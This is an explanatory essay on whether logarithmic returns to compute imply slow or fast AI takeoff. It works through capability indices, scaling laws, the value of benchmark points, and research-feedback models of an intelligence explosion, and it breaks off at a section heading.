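# What logarithmic returns to compute imply for the speed of AI takeoff

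## What does it mean that capability grows with the logarithm of compute?

AI systems tend to improve with the logarithm of compute. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train, test or run a system, usually measured in arithmetic operations. The logarithm means that each time compute is multiplied by a fixed factor, a capability score rises by the same number of points. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, gave the idea its best-known wording in his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*. He wrote that the intelligence of a model "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it", and that those resources are chiefly training compute, data and inference compute (the compute used to run a finished model).

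Logarithms grow slowly. If going from 10 units of compute to 100 produces a certain improvement, the next improvement of that size requires going from 100 to 1,000, which takes ten times as much additional compute. People disagree about whether this settles anything about the future of AI. Most of the disagreement is about takeoff, the transition from AI that can do AI research unaided to AI far beyond human ability. A fast takeoff takes about a year or less. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

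### The claim as an equation

Altman's sentence has no units in it. A version that one can calculate with is

S = a ln(A × T)

where S is a capability score, T is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency and a is the slope, the number of points that one natural-log unit of compute buys. (One natural-log unit is a multiplication by e, about 2.72.) Strictly there should be a constant at the end, but a suitable choice of unit for compute makes it vanish.

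T covers only the final training run. It excludes experiment compute, which developers use for trial runs and tests during research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. T also excludes inference compute, so the equation is a narrower claim than Altman's. That difference has mattered more since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer and so turn extra inference compute into better scores.

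Algorithmic efficiency, A, is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. If researchers can get the same result with half the operations, A doubles. Cunningham and colleagues measure it by the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, at predicting text. That time fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so by this measure A rose 700-fold. The product A × T is called effective compute. Since ln(A × T) = ln A + ln T, doubling A adds the same number of points as doubling T, a ln 2. Under this equation, a developer with a fixed stock of chips can still raise capability by writing better software.

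The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, scores models on one scale even if they took different tests. Cunningham and colleagues regress the ECI on the natural log of training compute and get a slope of roughly 6.5. Doubling effective compute therefore adds 6.5 × 0.693, or about 4.5 points, and a tenfold increase adds 6.5 × 2.303, or about 15 points. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 126, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. At this slope, the 24-point difference corresponds to about 40 times as much effective compute.

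### Loss, single benchmarks and composite indices

People who say that AI scales logarithmically may be thinking of any of three regularities, and these do not have the same shape.

The oldest result concerns pretraining loss. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss (also called log-perplexity) measures how badly the resulting base model predicts text it has not seen. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that loss falls as a power law in compute. It is proportional to T^(−p), where T is compute and p is around 0.05, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by about 0.89. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind refined this formula by including a floor, the loss that remains however much compute is used, because text is partly unpredictable. They also showed that developers had been building models too large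 for the amount of training text they used.

A power law with so small an exponent is hard to tell apart from a logarithm over short stretches, because T^(−p) equals e^(−p ln T), which is close to 1 − p ln T when p ln T is small. Over longer stretches the power law flattens, even with T on a logarithmic axis. With p at 0.05, the first tenfold increase in T removes 10.9% of the original loss, the second 9.7%, and the third 8.6%.

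Scores on a single benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test questions, instead follow an S-curve when plotted against the log of compute. Weak models score near zero or at the level of guessing, and strong models score near 100%. The curve flattens at the top because the test has no harder questions left, so the flattening isn't evidence that the models have stopped improving.

Composite indices get round that ceiling by joining many benchmarks of different difficulty. The ECI grew out of a framework by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The approach comes from educational testing, where it lets examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the core formula. The expected score P of a model on a benchmark is

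P = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(S − D)))

where S is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's own slope, which governs how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the table of results, then stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of June 2024, sits at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The unit is arbitrary and the scale has no maximum, as Epoch AI's *FAQ* points out.

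Differences in benchmark slopes explain much of the confusion about sudden leaps. Two of the benchmarks in the index, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. To go from 20% to 80%, a model has to gain about 35 ECI points on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. At 6.5 points per log unit, that takes roughly 200 times as much effective compute for WeirdML and seven or eight times as much for ARC-AGI. The same rate of improvement in the models would therefore look like a jump on ARC-AGI and slow progress on WeirdML.

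The straight line and the S-curve are compatible, and a little algebra shows how. Let X be the effective compute at which models score 50% on some benchmark. Putting S = a ln(A × T) into the formula for P gives

P / (1 − P) = (A × T / X)^(αa)

so the ratio of points won to points lost grows as a power of effective compute. For ARC-AGI the exponent is 0.21 × 6.5, about 1.4. One doubling of effective compute multiplies the ratio by 2.6 and takes a model from 50% to 72%. Further doublings add less and less, because there is less and less left to win.

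The index is calculated without using data on compute or dates, so its nearly straight climb against log compute is a real finding. But the shape of that climb also depends on the logistic formula, which determines what counts as an equal interval. Another choice of formula would keep the models in the same order but change the shape of the curve. For convenience, Cunningham and colleagues define capability as e raised to the power of the ECI, and by that definition capability grows as the 6.5th power of effective compute. A single number also hides specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall score predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images.

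### How steep is the line?

The slope of 6.5 probably overstates the effect of compute alone. It comes from a comparison across models, and newer models tend to have better algorithms as well as more compute, so the regression attributes some of the effect of algorithms to compute. Ho and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by comparing models within Meta's LLaMA families, where the algorithms and data are the same and only compute differs. They found an average slope of 0.168 on their paper's scale. Across all models with known training compute they got 0.22, and they warn of the same upward bias.

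Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart on the paper's scale and 20 points apart on the ECI, so one of those units is about 24 ECI points. The slopes are therefore about 4 and 5.2 ECI points per natural-log unit. This conversion is rough because Epoch AI has since changed its fitting method.

| Slope (ECI points per natural-log unit) | Basis | Points per doubling | Points per tenfold increase | Effective compute needed for 20 points |
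|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Ho and colleagues, within model families | 2.8 | 9 | about 150-fold |
| 5.2 | Ho and colleagues, across models | 3.6 | 12 | about 47-fold |
| 6.5 | Cunningham and colleagues, across models | 4.5 | 15 | about 22-fold |

The compute needed to gain the same 20 points varies by a factor of seven depending on the slope chosen. That is a lot of uncertainty for the term Cunningham and colleagues consider the best measured in their model.

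The within-family figure is cleaner in principle but rests on three families, with slopes of 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12. The lowest slope is for Llama 3.1. In Epoch AI's data of September 2026, its versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) score 115, 125 and 129. With the same training data, compute is roughly proportional to size, so the first step increased compute about ninefold and raised the score by 10 points. The next step increased compute nearly sixfold and raised the score by 3.5 points, when a straight line would have given about 8. The line may bend, but the 90% interval for the smallest model alone runs from 104 to 121. Ho and colleagues could not explain this family's low slope and trust it less than the others.

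### What steady progress takes

How fast the score rises over time follows from differentiating the equation:

dS/dt = a (g_A + g_T)

Here g_A and g_T are the growth rates of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, in natural-log units per year. For the score to rise by the same number of points each year, effective compute must grow at a steady rate, which means exponentially. If it instead started at 1 unit and rose by 9 units every year, then with a slope of 6.5 the score would gain 15 points in the first year, 4 in the second and 2.5 in the third. Altman wrote that one can spend "arbitrary amounts of money" and get predictable gains, which is true on a logarithmic curve if the amounts keep multiplying.

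Epoch AI estimates that the best score at any given time has so far risen linearly, by 6 points a year among non-reasoning models and by 14 points a year among reasoning models from September 2024 on. Gaining 14 points a year requires effective compute to grow 8.6-fold each year at a slope of 6.5, or 33-fold at a slope of 4. These multiples include any gains from extra inference compute and new training methods, because the equation has no separate term for them.

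Chips and algorithms both contributed to the growth. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures showing that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. On the scale used by Ho and colleagues, the best models were improving by 0.55 units a year. They estimate that better algorithms would have delivered about 0.3 of those units with training compute held fixed, though their range runs from 0.1 to 0.5.

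The assumption that A and T are interchangeable may be wrong. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that algorithmic progress had been faster at large scales of training than at small ones. If so, some better algorithms help only developers who also have more chips, and growth in A cannot fully replace growth in T. Ho and colleagues raise a related possibility, that new algorithms make the line steeper instead of lifting it, so the same discovery adds more points for whoever has the larger training run. They did not have the data to test this.

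### What the curve leaves open

The argument for slow progress applies the equation directly. Gaining another 100 ECI points, five times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, would take nearly five million times as much effective compute at a slope of 6.5, and about 70 billion times as much at a slope of 4. Chips, electricity and money cannot multiply like that for long. On this argument, once their growth slows towards that of the wider economy, the yearly gain in points has to shrink too, unless algorithms improve fast enough to compensate.

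Altman drew the opposite conclusion from the same logarithmic relationship. *Three Observations* asserts that the value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential", and concludes that there is no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop. This argument is about money, and continued growth in investment would keep T growing.

The more serious objection concerns A, because the equation shows how many points an increase in effective compute adds but not how fast effective compute can grow. If AI systems take over the research that raises algorithmic efficiency, then g_A depends on S, and each gain in the score may bring the next one sooner. Cunningham and colleagues show that the explosion Good thought inevitable need not follow, because later discoveries may be harder to find or some other input may run short. In the version of their model that they compare with data,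 progress keeps accelerating without more chips or human researchers only if the product of three quantities exceeds one. The first is how strongly capability responds to algorithmic efficiency. The logarithmic curve gives this as the slope a when capability is e to the power of the ECI. The other two are how much extra research effort a more capable AI provides and how much extra algorithmic efficiency that effort yields.

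Progress can therefore explode even when the curve is shallow, if AI systems are useful enough as researchers. It can also stagnate on a steep curve if good ideas run out. The slope still matters, because if it were half as large, the product of the other two quantities would have to be twice as large for progress to keep accelerating.

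## Does a logarithmic curve mean the gains are small?

The best-known argument that logarithmic gains are small comes from *The Scaling Paradox*, a January 2025 essay by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. Ord argued that the straight lines in AI companies' charts show very poor returns. His main example was a chart that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. It plots o1's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students, against training compute and against inference compute. OpenAI's caption describes smooth improvement with both, but the horizontal axes are logarithmic. On linear axes, the lines would curve and become nearly flat.

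When a method needs exponentially more compute for linear gains, computer scientists usually take that as a sign of brute force. Ord's sequel, *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, 2025), compared o1 with brute force, using results from another team that had run language models on the same problems up to thousands of times and kept the best answer. That also gave roughly straight lines on a log axis, at least between about 20% and 80% accuracy, so a straight line alone isn't enough to distinguish a clever method from repetition. Ord guessed that o1 did better than brute force, but there was no way to check because OpenAI had put no numbers on the horizontal axes of its charts.

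The returns look even worse when measured by pretraining loss. OpenAI reported an exponent of 0.05 in 2020, which means that halving the loss takes 2^20 (about a million) times as much compute. Ord told the podcast 80,000 Hours that the industry had managed this once and that the next halving would need another factor of a million. He said of the halving after that, "probably it's game over".

The million-fold figure is for halving the total loss, which includes the floor that no amount of compute removes. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) uses DeepMind's 2022 formula to find that halving only the loss above the floor takes about 90 times as much compute. For many purposes this is the more useful figure. If L is the loss above the floor and an answer is n tokens (word fragments) long, the chance of getting every token right is roughly e^(−Ln), so when errors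 are rare the error rate is about Ln. Halving L therefore halves the number of wrong answers. Ninety-fold is still a large increase in compute, but developers have made increases that large before.

*The Scaling Paradox* also leaves open the possibility of fast progress. Ord allows that financial returns may grow quickly even where technical measures grow slowly, and that AI systems may become good enough to find better algorithms themselves.

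### Is there a ceiling on intelligence?

François Chollet, the AI researcher who designed the ARC-AGI puzzles, made a stronger claim in March 2026. He argued that intelligence has an upper bound, whereas Ord's curve keeps rising, though equal gains take ever more compute. Chollet objected to treating intelligence as "some kind of unbounded scalar stat, like height", and described it as a conversion ratio, roughly how efficiently a system turns experience into general understanding. He compared getting smarter to "making the ball rounder", where further work eventually makes little visible difference. He granted that individual humans fall somewhat short of the bound and that machines have faster processing and better memory, but argued that humans can get most of those advantages from external tools.

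The economics writer Noah Smith discussed the claim on his blog, Noahpinion. He thinks Chollet may be right about some kinds of thinking, and had suggested something similar a year earlier. He also quotes Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting events such as elections, because most of the remaining error is due to chance.

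Smith replies that AI's output could keep growing even if its intelligence reaches a ceiling. The number of human minds depends on the birth rate, but anyone with more chips can run more copies of a model. If N copies each produce an amount q, the total is N × q, and N can keep growing after q stops. AI could also gather the small unwritten tricks that make a company such as Zeiss, the German optics maker, so hard to imitate. More speculatively, Smith suggests that nature may contain regularities that a machine could use even though they are too diffuse for a person to grasp or explain to a colleague.

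That last possibility bears on Chollet's remark about tools. Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, points out that a notebook can store 500 variables, but its owner can still think about only a handful of them at once. Towell's example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins from the interactions of all their parts.

Nobody has measured where the ceiling lies, and it probably differs from field to field. Human forecasters may be close to it for elections, but mathematicians evidently were not close to it in mathematics, since an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture after it had been open for 87 years.

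### From a logarithm to a power law

The main reply to the argument from poor returns starts from Ord's remark, in the Forethought essay, that the horizontal scale of these charts is easier to interpret than the vertical one. The horizontal scale shows compute, which is measured in operations, while a point on the vertical scale, a capability score, is not a quantity of anything in particular. Whether the gains are small therefore depends on how useful an extra point is.

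Suppose that each extra point multiplies some useful output Y by e^b. Then

Y = Y₀ e^(bS)

where Y₀ is the output at a score of zero. Substituting S = a ln(A × T) gives

Y = Y₀ (A × T)^(ab)

Output is now a power law in effective compute rather than a logarithmic function, so each doubling of effective compute multiplies output by 2^(ab). If ab is below one, returns still diminish, but far more gently than on a logarithmic curve. If ab is above one, each additional unit of compute yields more than the last. At the steepest estimate of the index slope, 6.5, ab equals one when each ECI point raises output by about 17%. At a slope of 4, each point must raise output by about 28%.

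Chess is a good test because the conversion from ratings to odds is known exactly. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) collected data on chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that tenfold more computing power was associated with 242 more points on the Elo scale, the standard rating scale for chess players. The slope a is therefore about 105 points per natural-log unit. By definition, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one (counting a draw as half a win), so b is about 0.0058. This makes ab about 0.6, so a tenfold increase in computing power multiplies a program's odds against any given opponent by about four.

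In the board game Hex, the exponent is higher. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) found that a program with twice its opponent's compute wins about two thirds of their games. Odds of two to one for twice the compute mean that playing strength grows in proportion to compute, with no diminishing returns. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) found power laws in Connect Four and Pentago too. If these papers had reported only ratings, a reader could have taken the same results for another case of logarithmic returns.

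In games the exponential conversion comes from the definition of the rating. For useful work it needs a mechanism, and one candidate is the length of tasks. If a model gets each step right with probability p, never recovers from a mistake, and should finish the whole task with probability s, then Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, show that the longest task it can take on has

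H = ln(s) / ln(p)

steps. With s at 50%, a model that is right 99% of the time manages 69 steps, and one that is right 99.9% of the time manages 693. The second model's gain is less than one percentage point on a test of single steps and tenfold on the length of the task.

To see whether real models behave like this, Sinha and colleagues gave them a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but the larger ones stayed accurate for much longer. Even the best in that experiment, with 32 billion parameters, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Accuracy fell as the task went on, contrary to the formula's assumptions. Models that saw their own earlier mistakes in the conversation made more mistakes. Reasoning models did not have this weakness, and in a version of the task without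 separate turns, GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432.

### The same models on different scales

GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 24 ECI points apart, a difference of about 40-fold in effective compute at a slope of 6.5. The table includes hypothetical models at equal intervals between the two and a couple beyond GPT-5, and compares four measures of the same progress.

| ECI score | Effective compute (GPT-4 = 1) | Expected score on ARC-AGI | Time horizon (GPT-4 = 1) | Output per hour of an assisted worker (GPT-4 = 1) |
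|---|---|---|---|---|
| 126 (GPT-4) | 1 | 2% | 1 | 1.00 |
| 132 | 2.5 | 6% | 2.1 | 1.05 |
| 138 | 6.3 | 17% | 4.2 | 1.11 |
| 144 | 16 | 43% | 8.6 | 1.16 |
| 150 (GPT-5) | 40 | 72% | 18 | 1.22 |
| 156 | 100 | 90% | 36 | 1.28 |
| 162 | 250 | 97% | 74 | 1.35 |

The ARC-AGI column follows from Epoch AI's formula and its published values for that benchmark. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, the evaluation group that devised the measure, found in 2025 that it had been doubling about every seven months, and GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4. The last column uses an experiment from *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), in which more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did paid tasks with one of 13 language models or with none. They needed about 8% less time for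 each year newer their model was. The last two columns therefore show trends over time spread evenly across the score, not tests of GPT-4 and GPT-5 themselves.

The ECI is a straight line when plotted against the log of effective compute, while ARC-AGI is an S-curve and the time horizon bends steeply upwards. Output per hour also bends upwards, but so slightly that it looks almost straight. The time horizon grows as effective compute to the power 0.78, and output per hour as effective compute to the power 0.05. With an index slope of 4, the time horizon's exponent would be 0.48. Both values are below one, so even the time horizon shows diminishing returns on a linear compute axis.

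The length of tasks that models can complete also rose much faster than the step-by-step mechanism predicts. If 90 times as much compute halves the error rate, a 40-fold increase in compute should less than double task length, but the trend gives an 18-fold increase. Training in reasoning and the ability to notice and fix mistakes presumably explain much of the difference.

The flattening of the ARC-AGI column is unavoidable. *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) gives a short proof that applies to any fixed set of tasks. If each larger system can do everything the smaller ones could, the share of tasks solved never falls, and it cannot exceed 100%. The gains therefore add up to at most 100% and must shrink towards zero in the long run. The proof does not cover tasks added later or changes to the tasks' weights. It also does not apply to the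 time horizon, which has no upper limit because there is no longest task.

### How much is a point worth?

In *Three Observations*, Altman makes a stronger claim than the power law, that value is "super-exponential", but he gives no measurements to support it. If he is right, b rises with S, so each point multiplies value by more than the last. Value would then eventually grow faster than any power of compute, and spending exponentially more could pay for itself however shallow the curve.

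Most existing measurements point the other way. In the Merali experiment, basic earnings per minute rose by 1.9 cents for each month newer the model was. That growth is linear, which is slower than exponential. For training compute alone, a tenfold increase was associated with about 6% less time per task, though the true effect could be zero. At that rate, doubling a worker's speed would take about 250 billion times as much compute.

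An earlier experiment under the same title found larger effects. Merali (2024) had 300 professional translators work with models of different sizes. With each tenfold increase in training compute, they worked 12.3% faster and earned 16.1% more per minute. On the same texts, the same improvement in the models saved 21.1% of the time for translators who had been slow without AI, but only 4.9% for those who had been fast.

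Sometimes returns to compute are still logarithmic when measured in practical units. Thompson and colleagues found that ten times as much computing power makes three-day temperature forecasts more accurate by a third of a degree. At the oil company BP, the same increase was associated with a rise of 43 percentage points in the share of wells that struck oil or gas. An onshore well costs roughly $5 million to $8 million to drill, so for a given number of wells, each extra percentage point saves about the same amount of money. BP's returns were therefore also logarithmic when measured in dollars, which fits Ord's reading of the curve.

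The results for office work may reflect how people use the models more than what the models can do. In Merali's 2025 study, experts also graded answers that the models wrote alone, out of 7. These grades rose by 0.51 points with each tenfold increase in compute, and the best models scored above 6, while people without AI averaged 3.52. People working with AI averaged about 4.35 whichever model they used, as they improved weak models' drafts but made strong models' drafts worse. An employer who used the strong models' answers directly would have got the full improvement.

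That experiment also doubled the fee for any work graded 5 or more. If a model's grade rose steadily from 4.5 to 5.5, its fee would double when it reached 5, and a further rise to 6.5 would earn nothing extra. A LessWrong post, *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, raises the same possibility for research, where a $100,000 query might solve an open problem that a $100 query cannot. Close to such a threshold, value can rise faster than any exponential. Altman's claim would hold over a long period only if such thresholds kept coming, each worth more than the last. These experiments don't show that, and could hardly have done so, because the tasks took ten minutes to an hour and a person was in charge of every one.

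### Does any capability scale have real intervals?

A more radical objection is that "how much better" has no definite answer for AI. Someone who gets six questions right on a mathematics test probably knows more mathematics than someone who gets four, but not 50% more. Test scores rank people without measuring the distances between them, an objection the psychologist Joel Michell has long made to intelligence tests. The ECI gets its intervals from an assumed formula. The time horizon has a natural unit, but reading it as a measure of capability leads to odd results. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, at 719. If capability were proportional to time horizon, that one new version would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

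The exponential growth may even come from the human times used to measure task length. If the time people need rises exponentially with a task's difficulty, then steady progress in the difficulty of tasks AI can do will produce exponential growth in the time horizon. The time horizon also depends on which people are timed. METR found that its own engineers did some tasks from the maintenance of its own code about ten times faster than the outside contractors it had hired to establish how long the tasks take.

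If this objection is right, it counts equally against the claim that a logarithmic curve proves the gains are small and against Altman's claim about linear gains in intelligence, since both depend on the distance between points. It weakens the power law much less. Doubling every gap on the ECI would double the slope a and halve b, leaving the exponent ab unchanged. A more complicated stretching would change the shape of both curves, but the relation between compute and output would stay the same, because the score is only an intermediate step between them.

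We still have to choose an output that people can count, such as hours saved, games won or dollars earned, each of which has its own exponent. Scientific insight is harder to count. AI research is easier to measure than most sciences because one of its main products, algorithmic efficiency, has a natural unit, the number of operations a developer no longer has to run.

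## When can a system on a logarithmic curve speed up its own improvement?

The prediction of an intelligence explosion rests on an argument from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better successors than people can, and those successors could do the same.

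The argument gives a reason to think that each machine can design a better successor, but it doesn't establish how much better the successor would be or how long the design would take. An explosion requires improvements that don't shrink too fast from one generation to the next. If each improvement were half the size of the previous one, even an endless series would add up to only twice the first.

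A 2018 post on the blog of CITP, Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, used chess to argue that the steps may well be too small. For more than 30 years the ratings of chess programs had risen in an almost straight line, although computing capacity and the performance of algorithms had both grown exponentially. Suppose that machine design works the same way, so that exponential growth in the designer's intelligence brings only linear growth in its performance as a designer. If I is intelligence and t is time, then in suitable units

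dI/dt = ln I

and I grows roughly like t ln t. Between t = 1,000 and t = 2,000 it rises by a factor of about 2.2, barely more than if it grew in proportion to time. The post's author, who has studied computational complexity (how the effort of solving a problem grows with its size), finds such returns very plausible for machine design but concedes that nobody can know for sure.

Chess ratings are themselves logarithms, which is one weakness of this objection. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that chess programs' underlying odds of beating a given opponent grew exponentially over the same decades. We therefore can't tell from the history of chess whether a smarter designer works better by a fixed amount or by a fixed percentage.

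The meaning of the equation also depends on what the variable I measures. If I is something like effective compute, growth like t ln t would be a sharp slowdown from the exponential growth of recent years. If I is a score such as the ECI, which is the logarithm of effective compute, the score would rise slightly faster than linearly and effective compute would grow faster than exponentially. The objection holds only under the first interpretation, though the chess example does suggest that one.

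### Returns on reinvested intelligence

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had already urged people on all sides to write down their growth curves instead of arguing from historical analogies. He saw the key issue as the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much thinking ability a system gains when it uses its existing ability to develop better algorithms or get more computing power. In a nuclear pile, the corresponding number is the average number of further neutrons each neutron releases. If that number is below one, the reaction dies out. In the first artificial chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, it was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes.

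Yudkowsky sets out the case for an "intelligence fizzle" in terms of logarithmic returns. Most search problems need exponentially more work for each linear gain, so an AI that puts an amount of work w into improving itself gets back ln w. If it adds that gain to its work, it next gets back ln(w + ln w). With w at 1,000, the first return is 6.908, the second is 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing.

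A different assumption leads to the opposite result. Suppose human engineers double the speed of computers every 18 months, and then programs running on those computers replace them. The next doubling takes 18 months, the one after that takes nine because the programs now think twice as fast, the next takes four and a half, and speed becomes infinite after three years. Yudkowsky doesn't believe these numbers, but he does think research should go substantially faster once researchers can use its results to speed themselves up.

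There are historical examples of both kinds of curve. Chess ratings fit the logarithmic one, but Intel put exponentially more money and researcher-hours into its chips and got chips that improved exponentially. Chess programs also improved through better algorithms, which let Deep Rybka 3 reach a rating about 500 points above Deep Blue's with about a fifth of the computing power. Yudkowsky therefore wanted a model with separate inputs for computing power and for the accumulated work of programmers. It should be precise enough that its consequences can be calculated, and its supporters should say in advance which historical facts would refute it.

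In a very simple model of this kind, the growth of intelligence depends heavily on the shape of the returns. Let K be all the research done so far, let intelligence be some function f(K), and let new research arrive at a rate equal to intelligence, so that dK/dt = f(K). If f(K) is K, both research and intelligence grow exponentially. If f(K) is ln K, the result is the chess equation with K in place of I. Research then grows like t ln t and intelligence only like ln t. Intelligence is still below 17 after a million units of time, and takes about 370 billion units to reach 30.

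The powers of K lie between these two. Intelligence grows like the square root of time if it is the cube root of K, in proportion to time if it is the square root of K, and like time squared if it is K to the power 2/3. No power below one gives exponential growth, and any power above one gives an infinite value at a finite date. These results seem to imply that an explosion requires AI research to have no diminishing returns.

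That conclusion depends on the model's assumption that a given research effort always adds the same amount to K, whatever has gone before. But a good machine learning trick often cuts the compute needed by a percentage, so the same trick adds more to algorithmic efficiency, in absolute terms, when efficiency is already high. A model needs to allow for both this effect and the exhaustion of easy ideas.

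### The research equation

Most recent work on the question starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research produces technology. Applied to AI, it reads

dA/dt = A^(1−β) R^λ

where A is algorithmic efficiency and R is research effort, the combined input of people, AI systems and experiment compute. (There should be a constant in front, but a suitable choice of units makes it equal to one.)

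The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is zero, a team of a given size raises efficiency by the same percentage every month. If β is one, it adds the same absolute amount every month, as in the simple model above. If β is 0.5, its monthly percentage gain halves each time efficiency quadruples. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives examples of easy gains that AI developers have already used up, such as removing duplicated text from training data and choosing the right balance between model size and amount of data.

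The exponent λ measures how well research effort adds up when many people or systems work at the same time. At λ = 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate of progress. When λ is below 1, some of the extra work duplicates what others are doing. At λ = 0.5, it takes four times the effort to double the rate of progress.

Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

g_A = R^λ / A^β

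Progress is therefore a race between the research effort in the numerator and the growing difficulty in the denominator. If R grows at a steady exponential rate, g_A settles at the level where the two grow equally fast, which means that

λ g_R = β g_A

where g_R is the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency then grows λ/β times as fast as research effort. This ratio is r, the returns to research: the number of doublings of efficiency that come with one doubling of cumulative research effort.

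Under these conditions, the score S rises in a straight line because developers add researchers and experiments fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. S might therefore not keep rising in a straight line if research effort stayed constant. Economists can still use the past trend to estimate r from the growth rates of efficiency and effort before AI systems do much of the research, as Cunningham and colleagues propose.

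### Putting the score into the equation

To see what the logarithmic curve does to all this, hold training compute T fixed, so that only better software can raise the score, and leave aside any extra investment that more capable AI might attract. From S = a ln(A × T), the score then rises at the rate

dS/dt = a g_A = a R^λ / A^β

The slope a scales the gain in points but has no direct effect on whether g_A rises or falls. The score can affect its own future growth only through R. A logarithmic curve therefore doesn't by itself determine whether improvement accelerates. That depends on how research effort responds as the AI systems doing the research improve.

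Consider first a constant research effort. Multiplying Jones's equation by βA^(β−1) turns it into

d(A^β)/dt = β R^λ

so with R constant, A^β grows in proportion to time. The score then grows like (a/β) ln t. With a slope of 6.5 and β at 0.5, each tenfold increase in elapsed time adds about 30 ECI points.

Now suppose research effort R is proportional to the score, so that doubling the score doubles the research. R then rises over time, but only logarithmically. A^β grows slightly faster than in proportion to time, and the score still grows like (a/β) ln t, plus a correction that grows like ln(ln t). Over the long run, the score grows hardly faster than it would with a constant research team. The same is true if research effort is proportional to the square or even the hundredth power of the score, because any fixed power of a logarithm eventually grows more slowly than any positive power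 of A. This is a more careful form of the chess objection, which is right if AI's usefulness for research is proportional to a logarithmic score.

The outcome can be entirely different if research effort is proportional to a power of efficiency, A^γ. The growth rate becomes

g_A ∝ A^(λγ−β)

so progress accelerates exactly when λγ is greater than β. If λγ is smaller, efficiency grows only as a power of time and the score like the log of time. If the two are equal, efficiency grows exponentially and the score rises in a straight line, with no growth in outside inputs. If λγ is larger, efficiency becomes infinite at a finite date.

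In that last case, the score still becomes infinite on the same date, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit. Ord argues that this is true of measures of intelligence in general. Switching from a measure to its logarithm can turn exponential growth into linear growth, but it can't remove a vertical asymptote. The infinity means that progress keeps accelerating until something outside the equation stops it, and need not be taken literally.

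Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches the same threshold using stability theory. Burtsev measures capability by the logarithm of the cost of completing a fixed set of tasks. A small improvement leads to a larger one in the next round of development if the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which research gets harder exceeds one. In Jones's symbols, that ratio is λγ/β.

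There is one further case, in which even research effort proportional to the score produces fast growth. If β is zero and λ is one, ideas never get harder to find and parallel work never overlaps. The growth rate of efficiency is then proportional to S, and so is the rate at which S itself rises:

dS/dt ∝ S

The score grows exponentially, and efficiency grows as the exponential of an exponential. Ord derives the same pattern from the equation dA/dt = A ln A. This growth is faster than any exponential, but it does not reach infinity in finite time.

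It also depends heavily on the exact values of λ and β. If λ is 0.5 instead of 1, the score grows only as the square of time. If β is even slightly above zero, the increasing difficulty of research eventually slows the growth. With a slope of 6.5 and a β of only 0.05, the monthly gain in points stops increasing once the score is 130 points above the level at which research effort would be zero. After that the gains shrink, and in the long run the score again follows the log of time.

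### More copies or better researchers

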